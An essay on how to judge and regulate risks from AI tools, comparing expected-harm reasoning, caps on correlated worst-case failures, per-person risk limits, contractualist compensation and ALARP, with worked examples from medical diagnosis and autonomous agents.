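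Johanna Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) explains why judging by the average suits a designer better than a single user. In one example, a rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks someone who faces the choice once could reasonably choose the certain rescue. If a designer's software will make the choice 100 times, always choosing the certain rescue would save 100 people. Always gambling would save about 150, with a less than 0.1% chance of saving fewer than 100.

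The designer needs many more repetitions if the advantage is small. With a 34% chance of saving three, the gamble saves 1.02 people on average. Over 100 rescues, it would still have about a 46% chance of doing worse than playing safe, and that chance would fall to 1% only after about 27,000 rescues. Thoma also assumes that the rescues are independent. If one hidden fault determined the outcome of all 100 rescues, the original gamble would save either 300 people or nobody, with equal probability. Repetition would then give the designer no reason to be less cautious than the user.

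Delaying a useful tool can also lead to deaths, as Kalra and Groves argued for self-driving cars. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save ten lives a week if it is sound, but if it has a hidden fault, it would kill 1,000 people before anyone withdrew it. Eight weeks of testing would reveal the fault. Waiting for the results would forgo saving 80 lives if the tool is sound and prevent 1,000 deaths if it is faulty, so it reduces expected deaths only if the chance of a fault is above 7.4%.

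That result depends heavily on how severe the disaster would be. If the fault would kill 10,000 people, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of the fault is above 0.8%. Two experts who agree about everything except the size of the disaster could therefore reach opposite decisions, and they would have little evidence to settle the disagreement if such a disaster has never happened.

Severity is also hard to price. Economists can ask how much people would pay to remove a risk or how much they would accept to bear it. According to Linnerooth-Bayer, the two amounts match only for very small changes in risk. A person facing near-certain death can't pay more than they own, but might refuse any sum in exchange for their life.

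A tool may also harm people who get no benefit from it. It passes the usual test in cost-benefit analysis if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. A hospital's record-writing tool could therefore pass even if patients bear all the harm from its false entries.

A tool with high average accuracy can also fail everyone in a particular group. Suppose a tool diagnoses 990 of 1,000 patients correctly, and the other ten all have a rare disease that it never recognises. Doctors diagnose 970 correctly, and their errors are spread randomly across patients. The tool makes a third as many errors, but a patient with the rare disease has no chance of a correct diagnosis from it and a 97% chance from a doctor. Going to another hospital won't help if that hospital uses the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research by Bommasani and colleagues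 which suggests that systems built on shared components tend to exclude the same people.

### Capping severe outcomes

The argument for a cap on tail risk is that some losses are irreversible, and their probabilities are too uncertain for an average that includes them to be reliable. If one failure destroys a company, profits from its good years can't bring it back.

Correlated failures strengthen the argument for considering the worst case. Suppose doctors diagnose 100,000 patients a day, with an independent 1% chance of error in each diagnosis, so they make about 1,000 errors a day. A shared model with the same average error rate could instead be right about everyone on most days and wrong about all 100,000 patients on one random day in a hundred.

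| | Doctors | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors on a typical day | about 900 to 1,100 | 0 |
| Errors on a bad day, one in a hundred | about 1,070 | 100,000 |
| Chance that a 30-day trial finds no errors | practically zero | 74% |

Each patient has a 1% risk of a wrong diagnosis from either the doctors or the model, so a patient who thinks only of their own diagnosis has no reason to prefer the doctors. But suppose hospitals can catch and correct up to 2,000 wrong diagnoses a day before they do harm. They could then correct all the doctors' errors, but the model's bad day would still leave 98,000 patients with a wrong diagnosis. On average, 980 patients a day would be harmed with the model and none with the doctors. A good calculation of expected harm would include this overload. Much of the case against correlated failures therefore doesn't depend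 on a special rule for worst cases.

A second opinion from the same model would not correct any errors, whereas two doctors who erred independently would both be wrong for only about ten patients a day. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) attributes the general point to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that institutions lose the benefit of several decision-makers when they all use the same model.

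Sharing a model does less damage in some fields than in others. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the fear that a shared hiring algorithm would shut some people out of every job. They point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Sharing may also be uncommon in practice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found 42 models that different companies shared, but very few applicants applied to two employers with the same one.

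Medicine has no fixed number of correct diagnoses, so misdiagnosing one patient does not give another a better diagnosis. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future research, so their reassuring conclusion does not cover the 100,000 patients. In their simulations, a single system that pooled the information of many separate algorithms chose better candidates than the separate algorithms did, which suggests a remedy. If three models each erred independently on 1% of patients, their majority vote would be wrong for only about 30 patients a day, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

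### When a worst-case rule forbids too much

The strong precautionary principle goes further than a cap. As *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes it, the principle rules out any project with a serious risk, regardless of its expected benefits. But any choice could conceivably end in disaster. A spelling checker could change the name of a drug, and a tired typist working without one could make the same mistake. If "serious risk" includes anything that could conceivably go badly wrong, the principle forbids both using the checker and doing without it.

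*Gain-of-Function Research* discusses a weaker version from the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version suits tools whose rare harms don't appear in tests. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* makes a similar case for new medicines, because trials can miss harms that take years to develop or that affect pregnant women and children. The weaker principle is a good reason to monitor a tool and limit its early use, but it doesn't settle how much benefit to give up for safety.

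If a regulator refuses a tool, patients are also still exposed to the errors of whatever is used instead. Suppose a better model errs on 0.2% of patients on ordinary days and fails for all 100,000 patients on one day in 1,000. It would make about 300 errors a day on average, compared with the doctors' 1,000. A regulator who refused any tool that could fail that many people at once would cause about 255,000 extra misdiagnoses a year. If hospitals can't correct most of those, the regulator needs a stronger reason for refusing than the size of the worst day.

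### Are people as reliable as they seem?

Another objection to worst-case standards is that no human could meet them. The blogger alyssavance (2022), in the essay *Humans are very reliable agents*, argues that people avoid the worst errors remarkably well. One example is how rarely McDonald's staff shout racist abuse at customers. The chain serves 70 million people a day, or about 25.6 billion a year. The essay assumes that such incidents make the news once a year and that 10% of them get a story, which implies ten incidents a year:

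25.6 billion customers ÷ 10 incidents = about one incident in 2.5 billion customers

The arithmetic is right, but the 10% is a guess. If newspapers reported one incident in 1,000, the rate would be about one in 26 million customers, and if they reported one in 100,000, it would be about one in 256,000. Most customers who hear an offensive remark probably don't contact a journalist. A company that reviews its chatbot's conversations would find far more incidents than a newspaper would, so comparing its count with the McDonald's figure would overstate the chatbot's relative risk.

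The essay estimates that drivers make one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions, based on one death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions per mile. (That is a reliability of 99.99999999%. The percentages for driving and flying each have one nine too many.) Readers objected that a driver doesn't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, and that another decision can usually correct a bad one. They added that institutions catch people's errors and that jobs have developed around the mistakes humans tend to make.

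These objections show that the number describes people working with brakes, road markings, colleagues and managers. It would be much lower for a person's decisions alone. A fair test would put the AI tool in a similar system and compare the harm that remains after corrections. The essay is still right that a benchmark score of 99.9% falls far short of the reliability many jobs require against severe errors. Its description of self-driving cars as stuck in development is out of date.

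### A minimum for each person

The argument for protecting individuals is that each person has their own claims, so small benefits to many people can't justify a grave harm to one. A tool should therefore keep everyone's risk below some limit, and people should be able to learn about that risk, object to it and get help if the tool harms them. Nobody can guarantee accuracy on every query, so in practice the limit has to apply to groups of similar cases.

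Protecting individuals can conflict with avoiding disasters. Linnerooth-Bayer compares four risks that each carry one expected death in a group of 1,000 people. The last two columns of the table follow from the descriptions of these risks.

| Risk | Chance that nobody dies | Average deaths if anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of dying | 37% | 1.6 |
| There is a 1-in-10 chance that everyone faces a 1-in-100 risk | 90% | 10 |
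| There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| Two people each have a 1-in-2 chance of dying, and the rest are safe | 25% | 1.3 |

A regulator who wants to avoid mass deaths should like the last risk best, because it can never kill more than two people, but one who wants to treat people fairly should like it least. Ralph Keeney proved that someone who judges risks only by the expected utility of the number of deaths can't prefer the first risk both to the last for fairness and to the third for safety. Linnerooth-Bayer replies that people may reasonably care about how a risk arises and who controls it. If so, preferring separate risks to a shared one isn't necessarily irrational, but a regulator who does so has to give reasons other than the death toll.

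Consent can justify a risk that would otherwise be unfair, but only if the person knows about the risk and has a real alternative. Someone planning a holiday can easily do without a chatbot. An unconscious patient can't consent, and a patient whose only hospital uses the tool may have no other option. An explanation that gives the actual grounds for a result can help a patient or their doctor contest it, but it can't undo an injury.

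### Has the tool wronged the person it harms?

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses what people who benefit from a risky activity owe to those it injures. Contractualism is the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allows it. Some contractualists judge a risk by each person's prospects before anyone is hurt, and others by the harm that somebody will foreseeably suffer.

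Endörfer's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a plane. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten injuries can be expected. Airlines could pay $500,000 to each injured person or 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk. Both schemes cost about $5 million and have an expected value of 50 cents per person. Judging them only by people's prospects beforehand gives no reason to pay Jeb more than 50 cents, a result Endörfer considers callous.

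One could reply that people dislike risk and would prefer the larger payment after an injury. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds. But paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion. Paying only the injured is far cheaper and gives Jeb what he needs, so a company has good reason to do it whichever theory is right.

Suppose a tool halves every patient's risk of a fatal misdiagnosis, from 1% to 0.5%, but misses one patient's cancer that a doctor would have caught. Unlike Jeb, who gained nothing from air travel, this patient had good reason to want the tool. The decision to use it did not wrong them if we judge it by their prospects beforehand. It probably didn't wrong them if we judge it by foreseeable harm either, because twice as many people would have died from misdiagnoses without the tool. Endörfer accepts this kind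 of reasoning for ambulances, which may break traffic rules because they save more people than they kill.

The patient could still have a strong complaint about how the hospital used the tool, for example if the hospital skipped a cheap check, hid the tool's role or knew that it often missed this cancer. Endörfer argues that people can owe compensation without having wronged anyone, so the patient's family may deserve it even if the hospital did nothing wrong.

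The conclusion changes when the benefits are much smaller than the harm. If a tool saves doctors some typing but will foreseeably kill a patient, no payment can compensate that patient, and nobody else would have suffered anything comparable without the tool. On Endörfer's view, the hospital shouldn't use the tool until such a death is unlikely. This standard is very demanding, because almost any product with enough users will eventually contribute to a death. But the argument is a good reason to require much stronger safeguards for a tool that only saves time than for one that saves lives.

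### Limits that tighten with severity

A regulator can combine concern for averages with concern for disasters by setting stricter limits on larger failures, as aviation authorities do. If N is the number of people that a failure harms, a simple rule is:

highest acceptable frequency = c ÷ Nᵃ

Here c is the acceptable frequency of a failure that harms one person, and a sets how quickly the acceptable frequency falls as the number of people harmed rises. If a = 1, a failure that harms ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, and if a = 2, it has to be 100 times rarer.

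If the regulator accepts 1,000 single-patient errors a day, setting a = 1 allows a failure that harms 100,000 people once in 100 days. The shared model just meets this limit. Setting a = 2 allows such a failure only once in 10 million days, or about 27,000 years. No trial could confirm such a low rate, so hospitals would have to prevent the failure by design, for example by never letting one model diagnose everyone. Choosing a means making an ethical judgment about how much worse it is for people to suffer harm together than separately, so the regulator should state that judgment openly.

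### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law generally requires employers to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, often shortened to ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the idea in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In the notation of Learned Hand's formula for negligence, the employer must take the precaution unless:

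B > k × P × L

Here B is the precaution's cost and P × L is the expected loss it would prevent. Under ALARP, k is larger than the 1 in Hand's formula, though the law doesn't set its exact value. If a precaution costs $150,000 and would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, a company that only minimises total cost would skip it. Under ALARP the company would probably have to pay, because $150,000 isn't grossly more than $100,000. It could refuse if the same precaution cost $5 million. Contractualists can reach a similar rule. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's argument that people can reasonably reject a risk if a safer method would bring a similar benefit.

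A cheap precaution would make the shared model much safer. Every morning, doctors could diagnose the first 100 patients themselves and compare their answers with the model's. The doctors and the model would normally disagree on one patient, because of the doctors' own errors. On a bad day they would disagree on nearly all 100, and the hospitals could switch the model off. If doctors then diagnosed everyone that day with their usual 1% error rate, average errors would fall from 1,000 a day to about ten. At ten minutes per patient and $150 an hour, the check would cost about $2,500 a day, or roughly $2.50 for each error it prevents.

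This works because the failure is so widespread. Hedden and Raghavan similarly suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when everyone uses one algorithm. But the morning check would miss a fault that starts at noon, and 100 cases would probably not reveal one that affects a single patient in 1,000. The hospitals would also need enough doctors to replace the model at short notice, which gets harder if they have cut staff because the model works so well.

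ALARP has other weaknesses. Like a safety case, it misses any danger that the company has overlooked, and the company has a financial interest in judging precautions too expensive. A risk may also remain too high after the company has taken every practicable precaution. British regulators therefore treat some risks as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them, and an AI regulator would need a similar upper limit.

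### Three tools under the same rules

The table applies each rule to a drafting aid for office emails, a diagnostic tool and an autonomous agent that can change a company's files.

| Rule | Drafting aid | Diagnostic tool | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected harm | Use it if it saves more than its errors cost | Use it if patients would otherwise come to more harm | Use it if its work is worth more than the average loss |
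| Cap on severe outcomes | Keep it away from safety instructions | Keep doctors ready for a total failure | Block mass deletion and large payments |
| Minimum for each person | Let recipients correct mistakes about them | Measure errors for each group, tell patients and compensate them | Protect customers whose data it can reach |
| Limits that tighten with severity | Tolerate awkward wording but few wrong figures | Allow more false alarms than missed emergencies | Allow small mistakes but almost no irreversible ones |
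| ALARP | Highlight changed names and numbers | Compare a daily sample with doctors' answers | Keep backups and require approval for risky actions |

Average harm is usually a good guide for the drafting aid, because most errors are minor and the user can read the email before sending it. It is no longer a good guide if a hospital uses the same software for discharge letters, because a wrong dose could kill a patient who never chose the tool, while the main benefit is still saved time.

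Expected harm should count most in judging the diagnostic tool, since using it and refusing it both put lives at risk. A regulator should still reject the tool, even if its average results are good, if it always fails one group and the hospital could easily send those patients to a doctor.

The autonomous agent needs the firmest limits on severe outcomes. Suppose it earns its owner $200 a day but has a 1-in-10,000 chance each day of deleting records worth $1 million. The expected loss is $100 a day, so the agent is still profitable on average. A backup that costs $5 a day and reduces the loss from a deletion to $10,000 would raise the average profit from $100 to $194 a day, so even an owner who cares only about averages should use it.

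The owner's incentive is much weaker if the records belong to customers who would bear the loss. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk or work within limits that its developer sets. Copying the user is reasonable when only the user's money is at stake, but if the agent can destroy other people's records, the developer should build in limits that the user can't switch off.
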